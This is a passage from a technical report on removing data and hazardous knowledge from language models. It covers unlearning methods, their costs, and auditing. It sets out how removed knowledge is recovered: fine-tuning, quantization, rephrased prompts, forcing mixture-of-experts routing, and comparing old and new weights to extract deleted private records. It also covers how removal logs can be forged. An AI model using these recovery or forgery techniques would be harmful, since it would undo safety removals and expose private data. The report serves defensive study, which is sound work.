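Filtering also leaves trusted users without the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company with private weights could give some users, such as vaccine researchers, access to a database of the missing material. Rathi and Radford suggest training a copy of the model on the removed text. They found that filtering has most of its effect early in training, so they expect this added training to take the developer much less computation than a new run, while still taking an attacker a lot. Both options require extra work for each kind of user, whereas the original training run produces GRAM's modules.

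The database works because filtered models can use information in the prompt, but attackers can supply information that way too. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology abstracts, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant abstract with each one. Adding circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal activity on hazardous text, made the models much worse at using the abstracts. However, no combination of defences withstood an attack that fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstract with each question.

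Filtering out a subject may also make it harder to train a model to refuse questions about it. When Rathi and Radford trained models to refuse medical questions, those made with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Models made with token removal did not have this problem, and refused medical questions twice as often as unfiltered models. The researchers think these models learned to tell familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. If so, they could refuse questions about a whole removed field but might struggle to refuse questions about one part of it while answering questions about another.

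### Three ways to alter a finished model

Approximate unlearning can respond to a request that comes after training. The simplest method is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training on the forget set $\mathcal{D}_f$. It minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_f}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big],$$

where $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ gives to text $y$ after prompt $x$. This loss has no lower limit. Even after the model has stopped producing the text, each step keeps changing the weights about as much as before. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, found that the model's other abilities soon collapse and it writes gibberish.

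Their own method, NPO, slows the change as the text becomes less likely. It compares the current model with the original, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}(\theta)=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_f}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right].$$

If $\rho$ is the ratio inside the brackets, the gradient for each example is the gradient from gradient ascent multiplied by $2\rho^\beta/(1+\rho^\beta)$. At the start, both $\rho$ and the multiplier are 1. With $\beta=1$, the multiplier falls to 0.18 once the text is a tenth as likely as before, and to 0.02 once it is a hundredth as likely. As $\beta$ approaches 0, the method becomes gradient ascent. On TOFU's invented authors, Zhang and colleagues got reasonable results when removing half the data, while earlier methods struggled to remove a tenth.

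RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, changes the model's internal activity instead of its answers. Let $h_\theta(x)$ be the list of numbers that a chosen layer computes for text $x$, and $h_0(x)$ the same list in the original model. In simplified form, RMU minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_f}\big\|h_\theta(x)-c\,u\big\|^2+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_r}\big\|h_\theta(x)-h_0(x)\big\|^2,$$

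where $u$ is a fixed random direction and $c$ sets its length. The first term replaces the activity on hazardous text with something meaningless, and the second keeps the activity on other text the same. A larger $\alpha$ gives more weight to preserving other abilities. Developers usually add a similar term for the retain set to gradient ascent and NPO.

### How the knowledge comes back

In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, Proud and Fram (2026), of the AI company Reflection, tested whether existing methods could remove a chosen ability from a model with published weights, withstand attempts to restore it, and leave related skills intact. They used models of up to 8 billion parameters and harmless stand-ins such as geography, film directors and the programming language Perl. None of the methods met all three requirements.

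Trying to remove a model's Perl skills shows the difficulty most clearly. When Proud and Fram applied RMU to every layer of an 8-billion-parameter model, the share of Perl problems it solved declined slowly at first, then fell from 46% to 11% within six training steps. Most runs that changed every layer damaged other programming skills or produced broken output before the researchers could stop them cleanly. Changing a single layer was much more controlled, and all five runs reached the target without exceeding the damage limits. But fine-tuning on just eight examples then restored at least half of the lost skill in all five.

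Even unrelated fine-tuning can undo an edit. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on ordinary Wikipedia text, as a company might adapt a model to its own documents. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, although the text contained no special material on hazardous biology. The same training did not increase the filtered models' hazardous knowledge. Jin and colleagues also found in their REX experiments that training on general instructions reversed most of RMU's effect.

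Storing a model with less precise numbers can also remove an edit. Near a weight of 0.0123, a common 16-bit format has values about 0.00006 apart. If unlearning moves the weight by 0.00001, rounding returns it to its original value, while a change of 0.0001 survives. Gentle edits are mostly small changes, so they are the most likely to disappear. With two methods, the drop in the probability of correct Perl code was 2.3 to 7.2 times smaller in the saved 16-bit copies than in the 32-bit model during training. Proud and Fram also cite a 2025 finding that quantization to 4 bits, which people often use to run models on cheaper hardware, restores unlearned information.

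Rounding can also make an edit look more robust than it is if a developer tests only a gentle attack. In the gentlest attack on the Perl edit, converting the model to 16 bits erased 82% of what the attacker had recovered. But an attacker can use a learning rate ten times higher, and almost all of the recovery then survives the conversion.

Changing the question is sometimes enough to recover knowledge that unlearning seemed to remove. After RMU edits to a late layer, models often failed to rank the right answer first when completing a sentence about geography. But when Proud and Fram asked about each possible answer separately and compared how strongly the models favoured "Yes", the right answer came first every time. The knowledge survived even though these edits had exceeded the limits on damage to other abilities.

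Unlearning can take another shortcut in mixture-of-experts models. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *GRIP* that changing the router is often easier than erasing knowledge from the experts. The model then sends questions to different experts, while those that hold the answers stay largely unchanged. An attacker with the weights can force the model to use the original experts again, which recovered 11% of the knowledge in tests. Zhu and colleagues reduced this to 3% by restricting how unlearning could change the router. They tested models with 14.3 and 30 billion parameters, and many of the largest current models are also mixtures of experts.

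### Unlearning followed by distillation

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) isolated a common cause of these failures in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, using 100-million-parameter models. They trained one model on English and Korean and another on English only, then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until their outputs were almost identical, even on Korean text. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the bilingual model relearned it much faster than the English-only model learned it. The bilingual model's weights had kept something that its outputs no longer showed, so even a perfect match in behaviour would not prove removal.

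A new model with random weights, trained to imitate the same English-only model, learned Korean about as slowly as the model it had copied. This suggested a practical method in which developers suppress the unwanted ability in the old model, then use that model as a teacher for a new one. The student learns to imitate the teacher's outputs, so it mostly doesn't acquire abilities that the teacher retains but no longer shows. In both language and arithmetic tests, the students resisted relearning far better than their teachers, and in some cases almost as well as a model trained on perfectly filtered data.

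Training a student from scratch takes about as much work as retraining, so Lee and colleagues also tried starting from a damaged copy of the teacher:

$$\theta_{\text{student}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{teacher}}+\alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is random noise. With $\alpha=0$, the student is the teacher, and with $\alpha=\beta=1$ it is a completely new model. More damage makes the removal more robust but requires more training to repair. At its strongest setting, the method matched the robustness of perfect filtering with 60% to 80% of the computation, and needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

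That saving may be smaller in practice. The researchers compared numbers of training steps, but each distillation step also has to run the teacher, which by the earlier estimate raises the compute per step by about a third. The total would then be 80% to 107% of the compute needed for retraining, unless the developer had stored the teacher's outputs. The method makes more sense for a company that already plans to distill a large model into a smaller one, because unlearning first adds little to the work.

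Lee and colleagues also tested the method more realistically, on Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 with the WMDP questions. It made unlearning more robust, but general knowledge on MMLU fell by 4.88%, and other methods achieved a similar balance. Lee and colleagues blame the short distillation, which used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining. Even with longer distillation, the guarantee would stay approximate, because the teacher trained on the forget set and the student is therefore still part of the removal closure.

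### Limits on influence

Some methods replace test results with a mathematical limit on how much a record can affect the model. Differential privacy sets this limit during training. For any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and any set of outcomes $R$, the training procedure $\mathcal{A}$ must satisfy

$$\Pr[\mathcal{A}(D)\in R]\le e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal{A}(D')\in R].$$

A common way to limit each record's influence on the trained model is to cap the size of its gradient and add random noise before updating the weights. This method allows a small probability $\delta$ that the limit on influence fails.

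Suppose a model trained without someone's record would reveal that person's phone number with a probability of one in a million. If $\epsilon$ is 1, training on the record can raise this to at most 2.7 in a million. If $\epsilon$ is 10, the limit is 2.2%, which offers little protection. *DP2Unlearning* (Al Mahmud, Jebreel and colleagues, 2025) cites a recommendation by the inventors of differential privacy to keep $\epsilon$ at 1 or below.

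The limit weakens as the amount of removed data grows. Changing $k$ records instead of one raises the factor from $e^\epsilon$ to $e^{k\epsilon}$. For a forum user with 300 posts and an $\epsilon$ of 0.1 per post, the factor is $e^{30}$, or about 10 trillion, which is too large to be a useful limit. The developer would have to treat all of a user's posts as one record, which requires more noise. A publisher's archive is even harder to protect this way, because a useful model is supposed to learn from it.

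The same formula shows why the limit can't be zero. If $\epsilon$ were 0, changing any record would leave the distribution of models exactly the same. Someone could then replace the whole dataset, one record at a time, without affecting the result, so the model would learn nothing from its data. Exact removal avoids this problem because it requires zero influence only from the forget set, and only after the request. Xu and colleagues add that differential privacy doesn't carry out removal requests. It limits each record's influence in advance, but a withdrawn record stays in the dataset and keeps whatever small influence it had.

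Certified removal sets the same kind of limit on how much an unlearned model can differ from a retrained one. The usual method estimates how the weights would change if the developer retrained without the deleted record, then adds noise to hide the remaining error. The estimate requires the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. For a model with 1 billion parameters, this matrix has $10^{18}$ entries, and Zhang and colleagues consider computing it intractable for language models.

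Al Mahmud and colleagues combine differential privacy with something close to replay. They train a base model with differential privacy, save it, and fine-tune a copy on the original data to recover the lost quality. When a deletion request arrives, they return to the saved base and fine-tune it again on the retain set. The forget set can then affect the result only through the base, where differential privacy limits its influence. This took about half as much computation as retraining and closely matched the retrained model's performance.

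One version protects the training text by randomly replacing informative phrases with similar ones. Each replacement uses some of the privacy limit, so a document with 100 replacements at an $\epsilon$ of 1 each has a total $\epsilon$ of 100. The privacy guarantee for the whole document can therefore be very weak even when $\epsilon$ is small for each phrase.

Al Mahmud and colleagues argue that complete removal is "overkill". In their view, privacy law is satisfied once personal data is anonymous, and copyright law once the model no longer reproduces the original text. A low enough $\epsilon$ could help a developer pass the EDPB's anonymity test. But it would not resolve a publisher's objection that the developer copied its articles for training without permission, or satisfy a contract that requires the developer to stop using them.

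### When approximate unlearning may be enough

The best argument for approximate unlearning is that it works on existing models. Every other design requires the developer to have sorted data, saved checkpoints or separated parts of the network before training. Most developers who adapt an open model did none of this and don't have its pretraining data, but they can still run RMU or NPO with a few thousand example texts. The longest Perl runs took 1,000 training steps, which is far less computation than pretraining, so a developer can try several settings and keep the best.

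Circuit breaking, applied after training, can also work well when people have access only to the model's answers. In tests by O'Brien and colleagues, it did about as well as filtering when the model was not fine-tuned. It was better on multiple-choice questions and slightly worse when the model scored each answer separately. Unlike filtering, it also protected against prompts that supplied the hazardous information. The two methods together gave the most consistent protection, so a developer who filters still has reason to add circuit breaking.

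If the weights stay private, outsiders can't fine-tune them, round them to lower precision or force the use of particular experts, so the developer controls most of the ways the knowledge could return. But a developer that lets customers fine-tune its model gives them a way to restore the knowledge, perhaps by accident. The developer's own updates can also restore it, so the developer should apply unlearning after all other training, test the exact version it will serve, and repeat both steps after every update. Testers also have to ask for the same fact in several ways.

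Under these conditions, suppression can be reasonable when someone wants a chatbot to stop repeating an address, or when a company discovers a dangerous ability shortly before release. It is also useful during a slower removal. A developer who needs two weeks to replay the end of a training run could suppress a publisher's articles in the current model within days, then replace that model when the replay finishes.

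## Carrying out a removal and checking that it worked

After replaying part of a training run, a developer still has to check the new model, put it on every server and get rid of the old one. Xu and colleagues divide a removal into seven stages: request, scope, localize, execute, propagate, verify and maintain. The steps below roughly follow that order, using the freelance article from the provenance record as an example. Model A trained on the article twice in the second stage of pretraining, Model B continued training from A, and Model C trained on A's answers.

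### The steps in order

1. Confirm the request. The developer checks who holds the rights to the article, whether the demand covers copies on other sites, and what result would count as success. If the developer acts on a demand from someone without the rights, the mistake usually comes to light when the real owner complains.
2. Find the affected items. The provenance record should lead to the reprints, the translation, the synthetic questions and all three models. The most likely miss is an altered copy. A sign of one is that the retrained model can still complete the article's most distinctive sentences.
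3. Choose the route. Model A needs a replay from before the second stage of pretraining, B has to continue from the new A, and C needs new answers from the new A. A common failure is to choose a weaker method than the demand requires. The developer's letter then tells the author that the article is gone, while the engineers' change log lists only an output filter.
4. Run it. Starting from the wrong checkpoint is an easy mistake. In Abdullah X's system, checkpoint 500 holds the model just before step 500. Other programs number checkpoints by the last finished step, so their checkpoint 500 would already contain the influence of an article used in that step. The replay's log would then begin at step 501, after the article's first use.
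5. Test the model. Engineers sometimes test the full-precision weights and then serve a compressed version. Comparing the hashes of the tested and served files reveals this.
6. Replace deployed copies, including customers' fine-tuned versions and stored answers. If one server still runs the old model, the same question will occasionally get the old answer. Xu and colleagues warn that caches and replicas can bring information back after a model update.
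7. Delete old checkpoints and backups, once any test that needs the old model is finished. A missed backup may go unnoticed until someone trains from it and the next version predicts the article better than the cleaned model did.
8. Record what was done: the request, the items, the starting checkpoint, the hashes of the old and new weights, the test results and any known gaps. If the record lacks a fingerprint of the article, the next crawl may collect it again. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) adds that a developer who has issued proofs about the old model must update or revoke them.

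### Why the weights cannot prove removal

The author may ask for proof of the removal, but the new model's weights can't provide it. In the earlier toy run, each step moved a single weight halfway to a record's target. With two records per batch, the weight moves halfway to the average of their targets. If the weight starts at 0, a batch with targets 8 and 2 moves it to 2.5, and so does a batch with targets 4 and 6. Someone who sees only 2.5 can't tell whether the record with target 8 was in the batch. A log of every intermediate weight wouldn't prove the removal either, because the developer could list the targets as 4 and 6 instead of 8 and 2 and the arithmetic would still be right.

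Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, extend this argument to neural networks. They prove that as batches grow, it becomes almost certain that batches of other data from the same source can reproduce the original training steps to within any chosen error. When they tested this on a small network that recognises handwritten digits, the substitute batches gave weights less than 0.0001 from the originals, and about 0.000001 away when the batches were large. They conclude that a developer can only support the claim that it ran a particular removal procedure, designed so that outsiders can inspect it.

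Later work suggests that rewriting a log is harder than this implies. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) measured how much honest repetitions of a training step differ because of hardware and software. Existing forgeries often produced errors several orders of magnitude larger than those differences, so a careful checker would notice them. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) finds that, for simple models, a randomly drawn record almost never works as a substitute, so a forger would have to construct one deliberately.

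Bit-for-bit replay makes forgery even harder because the checker doesn't have to allow for any error. Replay still can't detect a swap between exact duplicates, since the swap leaves the step unchanged. Thudi and colleagues' main point also holds, because someone who has only the final weights has no steps to check.

### What logs, hashes, witnesses and proofs establish

A training log lets someone else repeat the recorded steps and confirm that they lead to the stated weights, but it doesn't show that the developer actually took those steps. If the developer gives an outsider a hash of the log on the day training ends, and a removal request arrives a year later, the outsider can check whether the developer has changed the log since then, but not whether the log was accurate to begin with.

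An outside witness can check some of the work. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, designed an audit for companies that pay someone else to fine-tune a model. The provider saves checkpoints and seals a record of every step. Only then does the auditor choose steps at random, load the checkpoint before each one and replay the training up to it. If $k$ of $N$ steps are false and the auditor selects $s$, the chance of selecting at least one false step is

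$$1-\binom{N-k}{s}\bigg/\binom{N}{s}.$$

If an auditor selects 10 of 200 steps at random, the chance of selecting at least one false step is 5% if one step is false, 23% if five are and 41% if ten are. To have a 90% chance of selecting a single false step, the auditor would have to select 180 steps. Replaying from a checkpoint also covers the steps between the checkpoint and the selected step, which raises the chance of detection.

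Xia and colleagues also tried prioritizing steps with unusual losses or weight changes. The most unusual group included 9 of 15 steps with altered learning rates but only 1 of 15 skipped updates. One article hidden in a large batch would probably not make a step look unusual either. The auditor can search all the listed batches for the article, but must replay steps to confirm that the lists are accurate. This is practical for models of a useful size, since Xia and colleagues reproduced 2,100 fine-tuning steps bit for bit on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

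Some special processors can sign a statement about which program they have loaded. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey, describes a proposal to run sharded training inside such protected hardware. The signature shows that the processor loaded the right removal program, but according to *Towards Verifiable Federated Unlearning* (2025), it does not guarantee that the program ran to the end without interference.

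Cryptographic proofs can establish more. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that they did a calculation correctly without revealing the private data they used. *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (2022) combines a proof of correct training with a proof, for the person who requested the removal, that their record is no longer in the training set. In *zkUnlearner* (2025), Wang, Wu and colleagues have the developer commit to the original dataset and to a hidden list of records to exclude. The developer then proves that it retrained without those records, but doesn't reveal which ones it removed or how many. Because the dataset is fixed, the developer also can't secretly add new data.

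Proving one training step on 50 examples took just under a second, but the network had only four hidden neurons. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites about 15 minutes per step for a modest image network. At that rate, proving OPEN-1B's 80,957 steps would take more than two years, and each of those steps involves far more computation than a step for the image network.

Liang and colleagues therefore have the developer prove a test result instead. The developer commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses test texts, and the developer proves how the committed model scored on them. The developer can't adjust the model after seeing the texts, and the auditor never needs the weights. In the researchers' measurements, proving the main calculations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. However, the proof establishes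 only the score, which a model could reach whether or not it was trained on the article.

None of this evidence makes up for an incomplete forget set, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. The developer also has to show that its service uses the weights at the end of the log.

### Evidence for the person who asked

Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, argue that a developer should be able to offer evidence of deletion even when it uses approximate unlearning. They propose that the developer compare the old model with the new one. For an answer $y$ to a question $x$, the gap is the average over the answer's tokens $y_t$:

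$$G(x,y)=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t\big[\log p_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log p_{\text{new}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\big].$$

If every token becomes half as likely, the gap is about 0.69. An unlearning method counts as auditable if the gap clearly separates the forget set from the retain set. Tiwary and colleagues tested eleven methods on TOFU's invented authors, measuring auditability, forgetting, retained ability and how easily an outsider could spot the removed data. No method did well on all four.

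The proposed remedy first trains the model until the average token in a forgotten answer is about 400 times less likely than before. This makes the evidence clearer but moves the model further from one retrained without the data, which might still produce some of those answers with fairly high probability. The system then writes its replies with the old model and uses the new one to reject any that contain forgotten content. The old model stays in service with everything it learned from the data, so this method suppresses the forgotten content without removing it.

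The average audit score on the largest TOFU test rose from 0.944 to 0.997. On a set of news articles, the score for retained knowledge fell from 0.57 to 0.38. Tiwary and colleagues warn that anyone with the weights could use the enlarged gap to extract the deleted data, so the method is unsuitable for open models. The simple comparison is more useful than the remedy, but it shows only that the model's behaviour changed on the requested data, and the person who requested the removal has to trust whoever ran the comparison.

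### Tests for each kind of demand

| Demand | Main tests | What to expect from a model that never saw the data |
|---|---|---|
| One person's records | Membership inference, and prompts that try to extract the records | It treats them like similar records it has never seen |
| A publisher's articles | Give the opening of a passage and check for a word-for-word continuation | It still completes some common or predictable passages |
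| A hazardous subject | Knowledge questions, then a relearning test | It answers some questions from general knowledge and needs time to learn the rest |

The last column matters because a perfect removal rarely gives a score of zero. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* (Wu, Pang and colleagues, 2025, originally titled *Breaking the Gold Standard*) reports that models fine-tuned without the forget set still completed 0.4% to 1.3% of the passages from that set exactly on standard benchmarks. A developer who demanded zero would have rejected all of these exact removals. The remaining passages may still be a problem if there is a copyright claim, in which case the developer should search for missed copies or filter the outputs.

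A test can also give the wrong result for every model. *Deletion You Can Check* (2026) describes a membership test that an exactly retrained model failed, with an AUC of 0.257. Guessing gives 0.5, so the test was separating the forget set from the comparison texts quite well, but ranking them in the wrong order. The model had not been fine-tuned on the forget set, so the test was probably detecting another difference between the two groups, such as style or difficulty.

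The paper proposes an audit in three stages. The first accepts a membership test only if an exactly retrained model scores at chance level on it. The second measures how much the loss changes when no data has been deleted. The third requires each candidate model to pass tests of membership, of change specific to the forget set, and of general usefulness. The audit is practical for fine-tuning, where the developer can retrain a few models to check the tests and then apply those tests to removal methods that need less compute than retraining.

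Checking a removal from a pretrained model by retraining without the data may take as much compute as the removal was meant to save. The developer can instead prepare invented records before training, include a random half in the training data, and keep the other half out. The developer can later remove the included half and compare how the model responds to the two halves. Because the split was random, the halves should not differ systematically in style or difficulty. This tests the removal procedure, but it can't show that the developer found every copy of a real article.

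The test also needs to be run on the old model. If it can barely detect a record before removal, as with the sequences that appeared only once in the earlier study of near-copies, passing it afterwards is weak evidence that the removal worked. Wu and colleagues' test was much more sensitive on news articles, where Llama 2 completed 38.4% of the passages before removal and 1.3% after it.

A test with too few attempts can also miss leaks. If a model reproduces none of 300 randomly chosen passages, the true reproduction rate could still be about 1%, since a model with that rate would produce no matches about 5% of the time. To check for rare but serious leaks, such as a reproduced medical record, the developer needs many more attempts and several ways of prompting the model.

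For a hazardous subject, the developer should compare the model's knowledge score and relearning speed with those of a filtered model of the same size. If the model relearns no faster than the filtered one, it has passed the relearning test only for the amount and kind of training the testers tried. Its knowledge score also has to be low enough in absolute terms.

Passing every test doesn't prove that the data was removed. In *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) show with image classifiers that a provider can pass tests based on outputs while leaving the knowledge inside the model unchanged. Xu and colleagues add that a missing test leaves a claim unsupported, even if every completed test passed. For exact removal, the log is the main evidence, and the tests help catch mistakes in the removal process.

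### What the old and new models reveal together

An exact removal can expose the data it removes if someone has both versions of the model. This risk falls on the people who asked for their data to be removed, whereas the earlier proof by Cohen and colleagues concerned people whose records stay in the data. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Phi-1.5, a smaller model from Microsoft, on three datasets. They then fine-tuned again from the pretrained weights, leaving out a tenth of the data.

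The simulated attacker knew the first half of each removed passage (for TOFU, the question) and tried to recover the rest. One attempt used only the old model. The other also used the differences between the two models' predictions as a clue to what had been removed. The table gives the share of passages recovered exactly.

| Removed data | Model | Old model alone | Old and new together |
|---|---|---|---|
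| News articles | Phi-1.5 | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| News articles | Llama 2 7B | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| Invented authors (TOFU) | Phi-1.5 | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| Invented authors (TOFU) | Llama 2 7B | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| Biology papers | Phi-1.5 | 6.9% | 19.2% |
| Biology papers | Llama 2 7B | 5.0% | 7.5% |

They also simulated a medical service with artificial patient records. An attacker who knew details such as a patient's name and date of birth recovered 14% of the records exactly from the old model alone, 21% using the old and new models together, and none from the new model alone.

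Two defences helped only partly. Adding unrelated text to the second fine-tuning run reduced the leak only slightly, even when there was ten times as much of it as removed text. Adding enough noise during training reduced the leak to roughly that of the old model alone, but the new model was then barely more useful on the remaining data than before fine-tuning. Handling many requests together may not hide them either, since the size of the forget set had little effect on the leak.

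These models made two or three passes over a small dataset, so they probably memorized more than a model does from text it sees once in pretraining. The attacker also needed the probabilities of possible next tokens, which a service can withhold. But someone may have saved the old model's probabilities while they were available.

When a model's weights are public, releasing a cleaned version protects people who use only that version, but anyone who kept the old one can compare the two to recover the removed data more easily. Keeping the cleaned version private would prevent this comparison, though the old model already leaks a good deal by itself. For medical records and similar data, it is safer to leave them out of any model whose weights the developer will publish.

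The same comparison may work on modular designs. If a developer publishes a model with a hospital's expert module and later publishes it without that module, outsiders will have both versions to compare. If a module covers a hazardous subject, the developer can avoid this by never publishing it.

A company that keeps its weights private should switch off the old version everywhere when the new one is ready, even for customers who would rather keep using it. If an auditor needs both versions, the company can let the auditor test them on the company's machines before deleting the old one.

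## What each design would cost at frontier scale

Researchers have tested removal on models much smaller than those the leading companies sell, so the cost at that scale is a matter of calculation. Take a dense model, meaning one that uses all its weights for every token, with 400 billion parameters, trained once on 15 trillion tokens. At 6 operations per parameter for each token, training takes

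$$6\times(4\times10^{11})\times(1.5\times10^{13})=3.6\times10^{25}\ \text{operations}.$$

Unless a source is named, the dollar amounts below are calculations for this model.

### The price of one run

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert operations into dollars with the formula

$$\text{cost}=\frac{\text{operations}}{\text{peak speed}\times\text{utilization}\times 3600}\times\text{price per GPU-hour}.$$

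Utilization is the share of a GPU's peak speed that a program achieves. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% for pretraining. *FlexOlmo*'s 7-billion-parameter public model trained on 1 trillion tokens in three days on 512 NVIDIA H100 GPUs, which implies about 32% utilization, within that range. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) gives a price of $2.35 an hour for an H100 on a one-year contract in March 2026. With a peak speed of $9.89\times10^{14}$ operations per second and 35% utilization, the example takes 28.9 million GPU-hours, or 75 days on 16,000 GPUs, and costs $68 million.

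The total could change substantially with GPU prices and utilization. At the October 2025 price of $1.70 an hour, the run costs $49 million. At the expensive end of Denain and Wu's assumptions (15% utilization and $3.00 an hour), it costs $202 million. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists one-year contracts at $2.10 to $2.70 an hour in April 2026, which would put the run at $61 million to $78 million.

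The example is also smaller than current frontier models. Epoch AI expected about 30 models above $10^{26}$ operations by the start of 2027. The largest known run in its overview is Grok 4, which used about $5\times10^{26}$ operations, 14 times as many as the example. A run of that size would cost about $940 million at the same price and utilization. Epoch AI also finds that frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year, so some runs may already be much larger.

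Post-training and serving costs also matter. If post-training takes 5% as many operations as pretraining and runs at 10% utilization, it costs $12 million and takes 13 days on the same GPUs. Utilization is low because much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model spends most of its time generating text. Denain and Wu assume 5% to 20% utilization for that. Serving a million users who each receive 10,000 tokens a day costs $19 million a year, assuming 2 operations per parameter for each token and the same 10% utilization.

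A leading company can afford these amounts. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026. Getting the GPUs at short notice is harder. SemiAnalysis found that on-demand rentals were sold out in early 2026, and half the providers it asked couldn't supply even 64 H100s or H200s. A developer with a removal deadline would probably have to take GPUs from its next model.

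### Three requests

The first request covers 1,000 documents by one person, scattered through the training data. For designs that group data by source, the calculation assumes the documents all come from one forum with 1% of the tokens. The second request covers a publisher's archive with 0.1% of the tokens, or 15 billion. The third covers text about a hazardous field, only half of which the developer has labelled.

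This table includes post-training wherever the main model's weights change. A zero means the developer only has to delete or switch off a component.

| Design | One person's documents | Publisher's archive | Hazardous field, half labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | $80M | $80M | $80M, but the unlabelled half stays |
| 20 shards, grouped by source | $15M | $15M | $15M, but the unlabelled half stays |
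| Replay, data in random order | $80M | $80M | $80M, but the unlabelled half stays |
| Replay, removable data in the last tenth | Up to $19M | Up to $19M | Up to $19M, but the unlabelled half stays |
| Adapter for each source | $0.5M | $0 | $0, but the unlabelled half stays |
| Searchable store | Near $0 | Near $0 | Near $0, but the unlabelled half stays |
| Expert for each owner | $0.9M | $0 | $0, but the unlabelled half stays |
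| Removable modules | Too small a unit | $0, but not exact | $0, and the module absorbs some unlabelled text |
| Neurons for each source | Near $0 if the person has a mask | Near $0 | Untested |
| Approximate unlearning | Under $1,000 | $0.14M | Under $1,000, but the knowledge may return |

Replay saves almost nothing when the data is in random order, because the earliest of 1,000 scattered documents is likely to be in about the first thousandth of the run, and the developer has to replay everything from that point. If the removable data is all in the last tenth, the replay costs at most $6.8 million and post-training adds $12 million, almost two thirds of the total.

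The archive's adapter shows why small attachments cost so little. The program runs the text through the frozen model but doesn't have to compute gradients for the frozen weights, so it needs about 4 operations per frozen parameter for each token instead of 6. Let the adapter have a tenth as many parameters as the feedforward layers, as in the tests by Roland and colleagues. That is about 27 billion parameters if those layers make up two thirds of the model. One pass over the archive takes

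$$\big(4\times4\times10^{11}+6\times2.7\times10^{10}\big)\times1.5\times10^{10}\approx2.6\times10^{22}$$

operations and costs about $50,000. Removing a single article means paying this again, while removing the whole archive is free. The forum has ten times as much text, so removing one person's posts from its adapter costs $0.5 million. Mixing in ordinary text during training, as Roland and colleagues did, raises these figures.

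An expert costs more than an adapter because it is larger. With the same size ratio to the main model as in *FlexOlmo*, an expert would have about 237 billion parameters, and training it on 50 billion tokens would cost about $0.3 million. Rebuilding the forum's expert on 150 billion tokens would cost $0.9 million. If some of the person's documents were also in the public training data, the developer would have to retrain the base for $80 million and then rebuild every adapter or expert that depends on it.

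For approximate unlearning, one pass over the archive and an equal amount of other text takes $7.2\times10^{22}$ operations and costs $140,000. The small entries assume training on 100 million tokens, which costs about $450.

### Preparing for removal and serving the model

The designs that make removal cheap may cost a lot before any request arrives.

| Design | Preparation | Added serving cost per year | Added storage | Smallest unit | Guarantee |
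|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | None | None | None | Document | Exact |
| 20 shards | $226M | $366M | 15 TB | Document | Exact |
| Replay | About $1.4M | None | 81 TB | Document | Exact |
| Adapter for the archive | $50,000 | $1.3M | 0.05 TB | Source, or a document by retraining the adapter | Exact |
| Searchable store for the archive | One pass over the text | Depends on the search | 61 TB | Document | Exact |
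| Expert for the archive | $0.3M | $29M with three experts active | 0.5 TB | Owner, or a document by retraining the expert | Exact without router tuning |
| Removable modules | About $3.4M | $1.3M per active module | 0.05 TB each | Subject | Localized |
| Neurons for each source | Unknown | Unknown | Almost none | Source | Localized |
| Filtering before training | Up to $0.7M | None | None | Document or token | Exact for what the filter catches |
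| Approximate unlearning | None | None | None | Any chosen text | Suppressed |

Sharding is the most expensive design to run. If all 20 models have 400 billion parameters, every query runs 19 extra models. At $19.3 million a year each, these cost the developer $366 million a year. Retraining one shard instead of everything saves about $65 million per removal, so the savings exceed the extra running cost only with at least six separate removals a year. Each model also needs its own post-training, which adds $226 million at the start. Smaller models would avoid most of these costs, but 20 models with 20 billion parameters each are unlikely to match one with 400 billion.

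Replay mostly needs storage. At 10 bytes per parameter for the weights and optimizer state, a checkpoint takes up 4 terabytes, so 20 take up 80. In the largest test by Abdullah X, the log used about 200 bytes per training passage. With passages of 4,096 tokens, the example would need 3.7 billion log entries, or about 0.7 terabytes. The $1.4 million for preparation is the cost of the 2% slowdown that one source gave for repeatable training. The slowdown could be far larger on other software, though removal doesn't require the replay to match bit for bit.

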